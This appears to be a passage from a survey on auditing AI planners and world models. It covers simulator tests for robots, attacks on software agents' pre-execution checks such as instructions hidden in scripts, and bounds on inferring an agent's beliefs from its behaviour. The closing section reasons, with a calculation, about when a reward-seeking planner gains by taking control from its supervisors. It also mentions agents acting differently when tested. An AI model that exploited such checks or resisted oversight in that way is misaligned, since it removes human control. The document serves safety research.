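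In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

The simulator can thus find real failures. These examples don't show how many it misses, because the team chose only scenes where the video showed a breach. An auditor who wants to rely on a clean result needs to take scenes that looked harmless in the simulator and try them on the real robot.

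The tests probably miss some breaches. The team says the model is weak at simulating contact with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. This matters because many safety limits concern contact. The tests also end after 8 seconds, so they cannot show a breach that takes longer to develop.

### When the tester and the tested system share a blind spot

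A simulator's errors do the most damage when they coincide with the robot's. Suppose the delivery robot breaches its limit on 100 of 1,000 real trips, and the simulator is wrong about 10% of all trips. If its errors are independent of the robot's, it misses about 10 of the 100 breaches. Now suppose developers trained both on the same summer recordings, and 80 of the breaches happen on wet leaves. The robot slides because the recordings contained no wet leaves, and the simulator shows it stopping in time for the same reason. The simulator then misses those 80 breaches, although it is still wrong about only 10% of trips.

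Running more simulated trips does not help, because even a long record without breaches in the simulator puts no limit on the breach rate on wet leaves. A blind spot shared by the simulator and one robot can also distort a comparison between robots. A second robot, trained on autumn recordings, might still breach its limits only in situations that the simulator reproduces well. It would then look worse than the robot that shares the simulator's training data.

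In the Veo study, the main test's scenes resembled the training data of both the policies and the simulator. Gemini models wrote the captions for Veo's training videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro screened the safety scenes used to test policies from the Gemini Robotics family. If Gemini 2.5 Pro fails to recognise a hazard, the scene never enters the test. The trials on real robots are valuable because they do not depend on any of these models.

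### Checking a software agent's actions before they run

A world model can also check single actions while a system is running. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) studied this use in *False Prophets* for software agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Before a command runs, a text-based world model predicts what the computer would display, and the agent uses the prediction to decide whether to go ahead. If the world model wrongly predicts a harmless result, the harmful command runs. A single error can therefore be enough to cause harm, whereas some errors may cancel out when a world model is used to rank policies.

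Imgrund and colleagues assumed an attacker who can influence the agent's input and so looks for commands that the world model mispredicts. They distinguished seven sources of error and had a freely available language model write 100 short scripts for each. They then compared the predictions of two public world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), with the results of running the scripts in an isolated test computer. In their view, four of the sources are fundamental, and developers could in principle fix the other three.

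| Source of error | Kind | Output correct, Qwen-AgentWorld | Output correct, CWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a computation takes | Fundamental | 48% | 31% |
| Chance, or the order in which parallel processes finish | Fundamental | 31% | 9% |
| Unknown details of the computer, such as software versions | Fundamental | 41% | 9% |
| Things outside the script, such as the network | Fundamental | 5% | 11% |
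| Very long output | Fixable | 25% | 16% |
| Code that resembles a familiar routine but differs from it | Fixable | 91% | 31% |
| Instructions to the model hidden in the script | Fixable | 96% | 55% |

Running time is a fundamental problem because no program can predict, for every other program, whether that program will ever finish. Qwen-AgentWorld did best on the last two sources, which are well-known weaknesses of ordinary language models. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that training the model to simulate results taught it to ignore text that doesn't affect those results.

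Both models' predictions were too optimistic. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure) for 97% of the scripts that finished normally, but for only 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. For CWM, the figures were 88% and 1%. When Imgrund and colleagues let scripts run for up to an hour, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases.

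These percentages do not measure how often an agent would do harm. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real output exactly, so getting the time of day wrong counted as much as missing a deletion. The scripts were also deliberately difficult. Imgrund and colleagues tested the world models without an agent, and knew of no publicly available agent that relied on one.

One of their illustrations shows how a shared blind spot might arise. A script is supposed to clear out a working folder, and the world model assumes that the computer's settings specify the folder's location. On the real computer that setting is missing, so the script deletes system files. If the agent wrote the script on the same assumption, the check does not reveal the problem.

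Their recommendations treat both the agent and the world model as untrusted, and cover three levels:

- Developers of the world model should give it more information about the computer, such as the time, the load and the operating system, and train it on attacks.
- The agent should remove comments and unused code before the check. It should also fix random numbers and dates in advance and use the same values in the real run, since otherwise it checks one program and runs another. Where chance remains, it can ask for several predictions and compare them.
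- The real computer should limit the time and memory that a command may use. This has a price, because stopping a legitimate command halfway can leave the system in an unexpected state.

The checker can also create new risks. It keeps the session history to make predictions, so a password the agent has deleted from the computer may still be recoverable from the world model.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

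The two studies measured different things, so neither result can replace the other. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers evaluate world models for robots and finds that papers often claim more than their tests support. It arranges the evidence on a ladder from L0 to L7. The last column applies this ladder to the campus simulator.

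| Level | What it tests | Example on the campus |
|---|---|---|
| L0: visual plausibility | Does the video look real? | The cycle path looks like a cycle path |
| L1: logged-future prediction | Does it match recordings kept out of training? | The simulator continues last Tuesday's trip as it really went |
| L2: semantic alignment | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | The robot in the video is delivering a parcel |
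| L3: physical plausibility | Does it obey basic physics? | Cyclists do not pass through parked vans |
| L4: action controllability | Do different actions have the right effects? | Braking later takes the robot as far onto the path as it would in reality |
| L5: outcome fidelity | Are predicted rewards, successes and breaches accurate? | A version that breaches on 8% of real trips does so on 8% of simulated ones |
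| L6: policy evaluation and ranking | Does the comparison of policies agree with reality? | Version A beats version B in both |
| L7: planning utility | Does using the model lead to better decisions? | A robot that plans with the model does better on the real campus |

L0 to L3 are enough to support a claim that a model produces realistic video. L4 is the first level that requires the model to predict the consequences of actions correctly. To claim that a simulator can evaluate policies, developers should run fixed policies in it and show that the resulting values or ranking match those in the real world, ideally with support from L4 and L5. Video quality can't replace this test. Yu and colleagues cite two benchmarks that measured both video quality and practical use, and in both, better-looking models were not reliably more useful.

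A world model can pass one level without passing the level before it. The campus simulator that showed a quarter of all breaches passes the ranking test at L6 but fails at L5, the level that matters most when auditing a cost limit.

Yu and colleagues assign a level only where a paper reports a number for it. They place the Veo study at L6 because it compares success rates, but assign no level to the scenes with the hand and the laptop, which count as qualitative findings. They do not place *False Prophets*, which is about text, not robots. By the same rule, *False Prophets* would belong at L4 and L5 because it compares the predicted output and exit code of each command with the real ones. It has no result at L6 or L7 because it did not involve an agent.

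Even L6 covers only the policies that someone tested. A planner or training program that searches for high scores in the simulator can reach situations that none of those policies visited. For this case Yu and colleagues define an exploitability gap:

$$\text{XGap} = \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy that an optimiser found by using the model, $\hat{J}$ is its predicted return and $J$ is its real return. A large positive gap means that the optimiser found behaviour that works only in the model. Yu and colleagues reviewed about forty works on environment models, policy evaluation and related uses, and found that roughly a dozen reported a ranking test and essentially none reported this gap. Younger's comparison of predicted and received return, described in the previous section, measures this kind of gap. If a developer trains a robot in a simulator and then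 tests it in the same one, the test gives only $\hat{J}$, so it cannot reveal the gap.

*WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, replaces what an agent perceives with the world model's predictions and measures how much of the agent's real performance remains.

Full tests at the upper levels are expensive on real robots, so Yu and colleagues suggest a minimum. They propose that developers try different actions from the same starting position on a few tasks, rank three to five policies of clearly different strength, and carry out the plans that score best in the model to see whether they succeed. They also call for worst-case tests where safety is at stake.

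### Validation for an intended use

Yu and colleagues want developers to declare in advance what a world model is for, including the tasks, the kind of policy, the length of the predictions and the decision it will inform. In July 2026, Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* made a similar argument for oversight. Rules for AI have mostly addressed what a system generates and what it is allowed to do. The article adds the validity of the learned environment as a third subject, because developers who reuse a flawed environment can pass its error on to every system they train in it and every certificate based on it.

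Stanford Law School's article would require validation when a model's predictions move physical equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification on which others rely, rather than for whole classes of model such as simulators or planners. The campus simulator could then pass for choosing between versions A and B but fail for certifying A. A rule for all simulators would have to treat both uses alike. The article also notes that the functions of world models overlap and their designs are still changing.

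Validation by use can stop applying when the use changes, even if nobody has changed the model. A team that validated its simulator for ranking policies may start relying on the breach rates too, because they appear on the same screen. It helps if the validation, like any audit claim, states its limits, including the horizon, any adversary and the remaining failure modes, as Wang and colleagues ask. For the campus simulator, the claim might read: "The simulator ranks delivery policies by breach rate on dry paths, for trips of up to ten minutes with nobody interfering. It understates the breach rates and has not been tested on wet leaves."

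The article also says that whoever deploys a system should be able to state what real-world evidence supports the test environment, whether anyone has independently tested that results carry over to reality, and who can stop the deployment. It calls for a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did, along with the model and simulator versions. If someone later discovers the error about wet leaves, they can use the version numbers to find which robots and certificates depended on it.

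## What can be inferred about a planner from its behaviour

Tests on a real campus or in a simulator cover only the situations that somebody ran, but an auditor would also like to predict what a planner will do in untested ones. This may be possible because a planner chooses the action that scores best under its world model. Its past choices therefore carry information about the world model, which also shapes its future choices. Several recent papers work out mathematically how much can be inferred this way. Their methods need no access to weights or plans, so an auditor who can only run behavioural tests can use them.

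### Grounding and weak predictability

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent (any system that chooses actions) that maximises expected utility according to an internal model. The auditor cannot inspect this model, but knows how often each outcome follows each decision in the training environment and how much utility results.

The internal model is a structural causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives a rule for how other variables and hidden influences determine the value of each. It can be used to work out what would happen if someone set a variable to a fixed value from outside, which may not be possible with a model that only predicts the next state. Bellot and colleagues use it to describe an agent's choices and do not claim that the agent contains it as a component. They call any probability that follows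 from the model a belief.

To link the internal model to the world, they assume that the agent is grounded. An agent is grounded in an environment if its internal model gives the correct probabilities for everything that can follow from each decision there:

$$P^{\widehat{M}_d}(V) = P^{M_d}(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d$$

Here $M$ is the real environment, $\widehat{M}$ is the internal model and $V$ stands for all the variables. A delivery robot trained for a long time on one campus might come close to this, but being grounded in that campus does not imply being grounded in a new one.

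An auditor can rule out a decision in a new situation if it is worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the data. The agent is weakly predictable in that situation if the auditor can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the auditor can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is often sufficient for auditing a limit, if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

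### Two internal models that fit the same data

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure is also either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which stand for everything nobody measures, such as fitness. The system is grounded, so it knows exactly how often patients recover with each treatment.

Now some patients start taking a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. The table shows who recovers with treatment 0 and with treatment 1, in that order:

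| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovery without the drug (both models) | Recovery with the drug, model A | Recovery with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

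Models A and B make the same predictions for every patient without the drug, so no amount of data from the old clinic can distinguish them. With the drug, a system that uses model A chooses treatment 1 (0.8 against 0.2), while a system that uses model B chooses treatment 0 (0.8 against 0.4), so the auditor cannot know which choice to expect.

The models still give the same results for types 1 and 4, because these patients had a blood pressure of 1 anyway and the drug changes nothing for them. The models differ only on the 60% of patients whom nobody has observed at that blood pressure. The auditor cannot assume that these patients would respond like the others, since the hidden traits that gave them a different blood pressure may also affect their recovery.

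### When an auditor can rule out a decision

The preference gap in favour of a treatment is the recovery rate that the internal model predicts for it minus the rate predicted for the other treatment. In the data, 40% of all patients have a blood pressure of 1 and recover with treatment 1, and 20% have a blood pressure of 1 and recover with treatment 0. The patients the auditor has seen therefore contribute 0.2 to the gap in favour of treatment 1. If the internal model predicts that the unseen 60% recover only with treatment 0, that gap is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If it predicts that they recover only with treatment 1, the gap is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the gap in favour of treatment 0 is −0.8. The auditor can rule out a treatment only if the worst-case gap in favour of the other is above 0. Both worst-case gaps are negative, so the auditor can't rule out either treatment.

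Their Theorem 1 generalises this calculation. The auditor can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when some alternative $d$ still does better after every unseen case counts as a failure for $d$ and as a success for $d^*$. In symbols, the condition is

$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+u_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}$$

For each decision, $u$ is the share of unseen cases, meaning those in which the variable did not have the value that the intervention will fix. The term $q$ is the share of cases in which the variable did have that value and the agent's observations before deciding were the same as now, and $m$ is the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both denominators include the unseen cases, but the right-hand numerator is the only numerator that does, because only $d^*$ gets credit for them. In the medical example, the agent observes nothing before deciding,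 so both denominators equal 1. The left side minus the right side is then −0.4 if $d$ is treatment 1 and −0.8 if $d$ is treatment 0.

The condition is strict. In an example like the medical one, one treatment's lead cannot exceed the share of patients already seen at the new blood pressure, so the auditor can rule anything out only if that share is above one half. Suppose the ground was wet on 20% of the delivery robot's recorded trips, and the university then installs sprinklers that keep it wet all the time. The theorem excludes no route, even one where every recorded delivery failed. If the robot's internal model contains a suitable hidden influence, the robot can predict that this route would have worked on the other 80% of trips if the ground had been wet.

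Whenever the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two internal models that fit the data perfectly but lead to different choices, however large the sample. Recording another thousand trips under the old conditions would therefore not show which model the planner uses.

### Weaker assumptions and vaguer changes

Real agents rarely satisfy exact grounding. With approximate grounding, the internal model's probabilities may differ from the real ones by up to a set amount. Bellot and colleagues set this limit at 0.1 in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. They estimate the bounds by sampling distributions within this distance.

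The agent may also be maximising something other than the utility in the data. In the medical example, this could be an internal measure of health that usually coincides with recovery. Similarly, the café robot's goal was to reach green awnings, although its objective was to reach the addressee's door. The CoinRun experiment, described in a later section, produced a similar error in a trained game player. Bellot and colleagues assume that when a patient recovers, the internal measure is positive with a probability of at least 90%. Lowering this figure to 0% makes both bounds −1, which is uninformative because the gap can never be lower than −1.

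| What the auditor assumes | Worst-case gap in favour of treatment 1 | Worst-case gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding; the drug sets blood pressure to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximate grounding, deviation up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A proxy goal that matches recovery at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure is 1 for 90% of new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
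| Something about blood pressure has changed, nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

An agent might also fail to distinguish between options of almost equal value. The auditor then has to require the worst-case gap to exceed some margin, rather than just 0.

The last two rows concern the change itself. In the medical example, everyone knows what the drug does, but often the agent learns only that a variable will behave differently, for instance because the hospital now serves another population. By Theorem 3, the auditor then cannot exclude any decision, whatever the training data looked like. The auditor can infer somewhat more if both it and the agent know how common each blood pressure is among the new patients. In the example, the new patients are older, and 90% have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% before. The bound on one side rises from −1 to −0.55, which is still too low to exclude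 any decision.

An audit claim is easier to assess when it specifies how conditions will differ from those in the record. A record from one campus cannot support the claim "The robot will also keep to its limits on other campuses" without further assumptions, because the claim doesn't say what would change. If the claim is "The robot will keep to its limits if the path is permanently wet", an auditor can calculate whether the record is sufficient.

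### What narrows the range

Data from several environments tighten the bounds. Suppose a new clinic will set its patients' blood pressure and diet to fixed values. If only 30% of patients in the original clinic had both values, 70% of cases are unseen and the auditor cannot rule out either treatment. Now suppose the agent is also grounded in a clinic that gives everyone the same diet as the new clinic, and 70% of patients there have the right blood pressure. Only 30% of cases are then unseen, so a lead of 0.4 in that clinic is enough to rule out the worse treatment. Theorem 2 lets the auditor take each half of the calculation from whichever environment gives the tighter value.

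This is a reason to vary the delivery robot's conditions deliberately. An auditor would learn more about the sprinklers from a month of trips with the ground hosed down than from a year of trips in ordinary weather.

Knowing the causal structure also helps. If the auditor knew that no hidden trait affects both blood pressure and recovery, the recovery rates among patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 would carry over to everyone on the drug. Those rates are 100% with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 0, so the auditor could predict treatment 1 with certainty. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption, which excludes hidden common causes only among patients who share some third trait, makes the bounds strictly tighter. But the assumption has to hold inside the agent's internal model. The auditor might find the causal structure in the documentation if the planner's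 designers built it into the world model, but would have to guess it if a network learned everything from data.

An auditor with more access can avoid much of the problem. The two models in the medical example make different predictions for patients on the drug, so an auditor who can query the agent's world model about those patients can tell which of the two it has. Running the agent in the new situation would also settle the question, if someone can create the situation safely and the agent does not behave differently when it recognises a test, a possibility the next section discusses.

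### Perceived fairness and perceived harm

An auditor may want to know not only what a system will do next but also what it predicted about the people its decisions affect. Bellot and colleagues analyse two such questions and get opposite answers.

The paper's measure of fairness is how much better or worse a patient would have fared, according to the agent's internal model, had the patient belonged to another group, such as the other sex. If this difference is always zero, the agent's decisions are fair by its own model. Theorem 5 shows that an auditor cannot usefully infer the difference from behaviour. If 70% of the patients in a group recover, the difference according to the model can lie anywhere between −0.7 and +0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and always includes 0, so the auditor can never establish that the decisions are unfair by the agent's own model, or that they are close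 to fair by it.

Perceived harm compares a treatment with a default. A treatment harms a patient who would have recovered under the default but does not recover under the treatment. Theorem 6 shows that behaviour constrains the agent's beliefs about harm. Suppose 90% of patients recover under the default and 30% under the treatment the system chose. Even if all 30% would also have recovered under the default, another 60% would have recovered only under the default. In the agent's internal model, the treatment must therefore harm at least 60% of patients. It can harm at most 70%, since the other 30% recover under it.

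The difference comes from what the auditor can observe. The data include a recovery rate for each treatment, and only the share of patients who would recover under both is unknown. But nobody ever observes how the same patient would have fared as a member of another group.

These results are all mathematical. Bellot and colleagues did not test them on a trained agent, and their worst cases allow for internal models that a real training process might never produce. The bounds show what an auditor can prove from behaviour, but the auditor may still have good reasons to consider one of the models that fit the behaviour more likely than another.

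### Recovering a world model from choices between goals

So far the agent has had a single objective. An auditor who can give the agent different goals learns more, because each choice between goals shows which one the agent treats as easier. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that reconstructs the environment's transition probabilities from these choices alone.

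A transition probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For the delivery robot, let $s$ be approaching the cycle path at full speed on wet ground, $a$ braking, and $s'$ standing still before the path. The auditor wants to know how likely a successful stop is according to the robot, and offers it a choice between two goals:

- Turn left, then brake at this spot ten times and stop successfully at most $r$ times.
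- Turn right, then brake at this spot ten times and stop successfully more than $r$ times.

Once the robot has turned, chance decides how many stops succeed. Its only real decision is which way to turn, and a competent robot turns towards the more probable goal. The auditor repeats the question with different values of $r$. If the real probability of a successful stop is 0.7, the choices look like this:

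| $r$ | At most $r$ successes | More than $r$ successes | The robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches at $r = 7$, which is the median number of successes in ten attempts, so the auditor estimates the probability at about 7/10. More attempts per goal make the estimate more precise. The auditor needs to see only the first move in each case, so the robot never has to carry out the braking. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete world model.

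Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow for a failure rate $\delta$. The agent has to achieve every goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. At $r = 6$, the wrong choice would have 35% instead of 65%, little more than half the best possible probability. A robot with a failure rate of 5% therefore cannot make this mistake. It can choose wrongly only where the two goals are almost equally likely, which blurs the switching point slightly. The resulting error is at most

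$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the depth of the goals, meaning the number of steps that the agent has to complete in order. The first turn counts as one step and each braking attempt as two (reach the spot and brake, then end up in the right state), so a goal with 49 attempts has a depth of 99. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is then about 0.073. It shrinks towards 0 as the goals get deeper, even for agents with a high failure rate.

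The theorem concerns the true probabilities, because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. An auditor is usually more interested in the agent's mistakes. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent chooses almost optimally by its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors. If the robot's world model put the chance of a successful stop at 0.9 when the real figure is 0.7, the robot would switch at $r = 9$ instead of 7, and the auditor would discover the overestimate without inspecting the software.

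Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises only the next step can make optimal choices whatever the transition probabilities are, so an auditor cannot infer anything about those probabilities from its choices. Planners with a short horizon pose a similar problem in practice. SafeDreamer compares plans of 15 steps, far fewer than 49 braking attempts would take, and there is little reason to expect it to choose competently between goals that lie mostly beyond its horizon.

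A further experiment tested the method on agents that broke its main assumption. The environment had 20 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities, and the agents learned from random exploration. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. This is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is very small, and a low average error can hide large errors in individual transitions.

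### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal, because small weaknesses compound when a goal involves repeating a task. If a robot completes a task with 99% of the best possible probability, and a goal requires it to complete that task 100 times in a row, it reaches only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the best possible probability. They prove that if an agent's choices depend only on the current state and the goal, any imperfect agent will exceed every fixed failure rate once goals can be arbitrarily deep.

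They therefore certify single transitions. An agent may be wrong about most of the campus and still be right about braking at the cycle path, and for some audits that is the part that counts. Their goals ask for an exact number of successes. The algorithm works as follows for 49 attempts, a failure rate of 5% and a true probability of 0.5:

1. For each $r$ from 0 to 48, the auditor lets the agent choose between "exactly $r$ successes" and "exactly $r+1$ successes", and records the first move.
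2. Suppose the agent prefers 24 successes to 23. An agent with a failure rate of at most 5% would make this choice only if the probability of success were at least 0.467.
3. Suppose it also prefers 24 successes to 25. By the same reasoning, the probability is at most 0.513.
4. The auditor checks whether the true probability lies between these limits. Since 0.5 does, the transition receives a certificate.
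5. The estimate is $(24 + 0.5)/(49 + 1) = 0.49$.

For a certified transition, the error is at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)$$

where $n$ is now the number of attempts, and $\delta$ must be below 0.5. With $n = 49$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $P = 0.5$, the two terms are about 0.011 and 0.014, which makes 0.025. The earlier bound gives 0.073 for the same 49 attempts. (Lu and colleagues report a larger advantage, because they insert the same $n$ into both formulas although their goals have a depth of $2n+1$.) Their bound has a floor, though. More attempts reduce only the first term, so with these values the error bound never falls below 0.014, and beyond roughly 1,300 attempts the older formula gives the smaller number.

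Step 4 requires the true transition probability, which the auditor has to get from a simulator, from logs or by measuring it. The certificate therefore shows where the agent's implied predictions match known facts, but the auditor cannot use it to learn about an unknown environment. For the robot, someone has to measure how often it stops on wet ground before the auditor can certify that its choices reflect that frequency.

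Lu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten agents that planned with incomplete world models, again in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They examined 100 transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. With 50 attempts and a failure rate of 5%, 23.2% of the transitions passed. With 100 attempts and a failure rate of 1%, 7.3% did. The certified estimates were clearly more accurate than the others, but an auditor who needed a certificate for a particular transition would usually not have got one. A transition may fail because the world model is wrong there or because the planner made poor use of a correct one, and the algorithm does not show which.

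In a maze with 625 positions, researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the paper. This suggests that certificates can help decide which tasks to authorise, although the researchers chose where to place the objects after seeing which transitions had passed.

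They argue that, without the external check, an agent's behaviour can mislead an observer. If the agent performs poorly in the real environment, the observer can find another world model in which the same choices look competent. An auditor who assumes the agent is competent might then attribute a false belief to it when the real fault is bad planning.

### How far the results reach

Both methods are weakest on rare events, which often matter most for a cost limit. Suppose a cyclist appears from behind the parked van on one approach in 1,000. With 49 attempts and a failure rate of 5%, the error bound of Richens and colleagues is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability of the event, so the auditor could not tell a robot that expects the cyclist from one that considers the event impossible. Richens and colleagues note more generally that agents with limited skill or horizons may never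 have to learn improbable transitions.

The theorems also assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. Even falling leaves on a campus change these probabilities. The original versions also assume that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops these last two assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin at every question, and we could infer nothing from its choices. The error still shrinks as the goals get deeper, though the bound is looser than for deterministic agents.

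Under the extension to partly hidden states, the agent's choices must reveal the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadlines. The agent can wander at random until it has happened to make all the attempts, and may succeed without noticing, so knowledge matters only for its first move. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. A time penalty might also invalidate the result. A delivery robot has deadlines and knows its surroundings only through its sensors, so the extension does less to bring the theorem close to practice than its title suggests.

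Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The formal goal for "exactly 24 successes in 49 attempts" lists all of the roughly 63 trillion possible orders of success and failure, but asking the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures is enough. If the robot prefers three successful stops in a row to a single failed one, its choice implies a success probability $p$ with $p^3 \ge 1-p$, so $p$ is at least 68%. Varying the lengths of the two runs narrows the range.

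These results are compatible with the medical example, in which perfect data left the internal model undetermined. Each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and recovery as often in model A as in model B. The two models therefore have the same transition probabilities, so the query method would return the same answer for both. It would miss the difference in how recovery depends on blood pressure when someone changes the blood pressure from outside. Richens and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that an agent can handle new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but needs this knowledge to cope with a changed environment.

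### Beliefs about the world and goals

The query method recovers what an agent's choices imply about the dynamics of its environment, but not the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues place it alongside two older problems. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a world model, and their method infers the world model from behaviour and the goal. An auditor who knows only the behaviour therefore needs either the goal or the world model to infer the other.

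Two delivery robots can both ride along the cycle path for different reasons. Robot C wrongly predicts that it will spend one time step on the path and subtracts 1 from its reward for each step, so the path scores 9 and the courtyard 6. Robot D correctly predicts six time steps but subtracts only 0.3 for each, the fixed penalty that the first section showed to be too small. An observer sees the same trip in both cases, but C needs better data and D needs a larger penalty. If both robots accept goals from the auditor, the auditor can tell them apart by asking how long each would stay on the path.

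Such questions do not help with the café robot, whose only error is where it expects reward. The method also assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given. If the robot treats "deliver the parcel" as "reach a green awning", its choices between delivery goals will not answer the auditor's questions.

Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle infer a planner's goal from its behaviour, but Richens and colleagues note that it can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments. To show whether the planner is seeking awnings or addressees, one of those environments would have to contain one without the other. A single trip there would expose the wrong goal, but someone would first have to suspect that awnings matter in order to choose that test.

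## The proposal to restrict planners that cannot be tested safely

An auditor can safely let the café robot choose between an awning and an addressee, because a parcel at the wrong door does little harm. The same kind of test becomes dangerous if a wrong goal would show only when the system could overpower the people supervising it. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that some future planners will pose this danger and that governments should not permit developers to build them.

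### Which systems the proposal covers

The article is about long-term planning agents (LTPAs), which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer plan A to plan B when they expect A to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the argument in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American policy group. His central example is a long-horizon reinforcement learning agent, a system that learns from rewards. He concedes that some LTPAs would be harmless or even "magnificent", but says nobody has a solid understanding of how to make those.

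The definition does not specify how long a long horizon is, and counting the steps in a plan is not enough to tell whether a planner has one. SafeDreamer plans only 15 steps ahead, but a separate network estimates the cost after those steps. A planner that adds a similar estimate of long-run reward to its short plans is pursuing reward far beyond their last step.

### Why a planner might resist its supervisors

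Cohen and colleagues start with a system whose objective is to maximise reward. If people may at some point withhold the reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it gets the opportunity. In the interview, Cohen listed the assumptions behind this, which come from an earlier paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne:

- The system forms and checks hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
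- It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
- It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the delivery of its reward could bring high reward.
- Experimenting with such interference is not extremely costly.
- Some course of action open to the system would succeed in taking control.

The assumption about interference resembles the problem with the green awnings. Suppose the delivery robot gets its reward when the addressee presses a button on a terminal. The training data would fit "delivered parcels bring reward" and "pressed buttons bring reward" equally well. A sufficiently capable system would find out which is true by pressing the button itself. If that worked, the main remaining threat to its reward would be a person who might stop it. Cohen adds that the probability of an interruption never reaches zero, so the system could always gain by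 reducing it further.

A simplified calculation shows what the incentive depends on. Let the reward be at most 1 per time step, and let the system earn $r$ per step on average if it complies. If it tries to take control, it spends $k$ steps without reward. With probability $p$ it then succeeds and earns 1 on every remaining step, and otherwise it earns nothing. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the attempt pays if

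$$p\,(H-k) > r\,H$$

With $r = 0.9$, $k = 100$ and $p = 0.95$, the attempt raises expected reward only if the horizon exceeds 1,900 steps. If the probability of success is 0.9 or lower, it never does, however long the horizon. The argument therefore applies only to a system that plans over a long horizon and is very likely to succeed.

The argument also assumes that the system pursues reward. This is a natural assumption for a planner that adds up predicted rewards and picks the plan with the largest sum. It is less certain for a policy that was trained with reward, because the policy may have acquired some other goal. Cohen acknowledges that many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He still expects capable reinforcement learners to differ from people in this respect, since an agent that considers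 different possibilities for where reward comes from should collect more of it. Cohen and colleagues also extend the argument to LTPAs without a reward signal. For these, $r$ would measure how well the system achieves its goal under supervision.

### The testing dilemma

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, describes the dilemma for testers. They need to find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the chance to do so.

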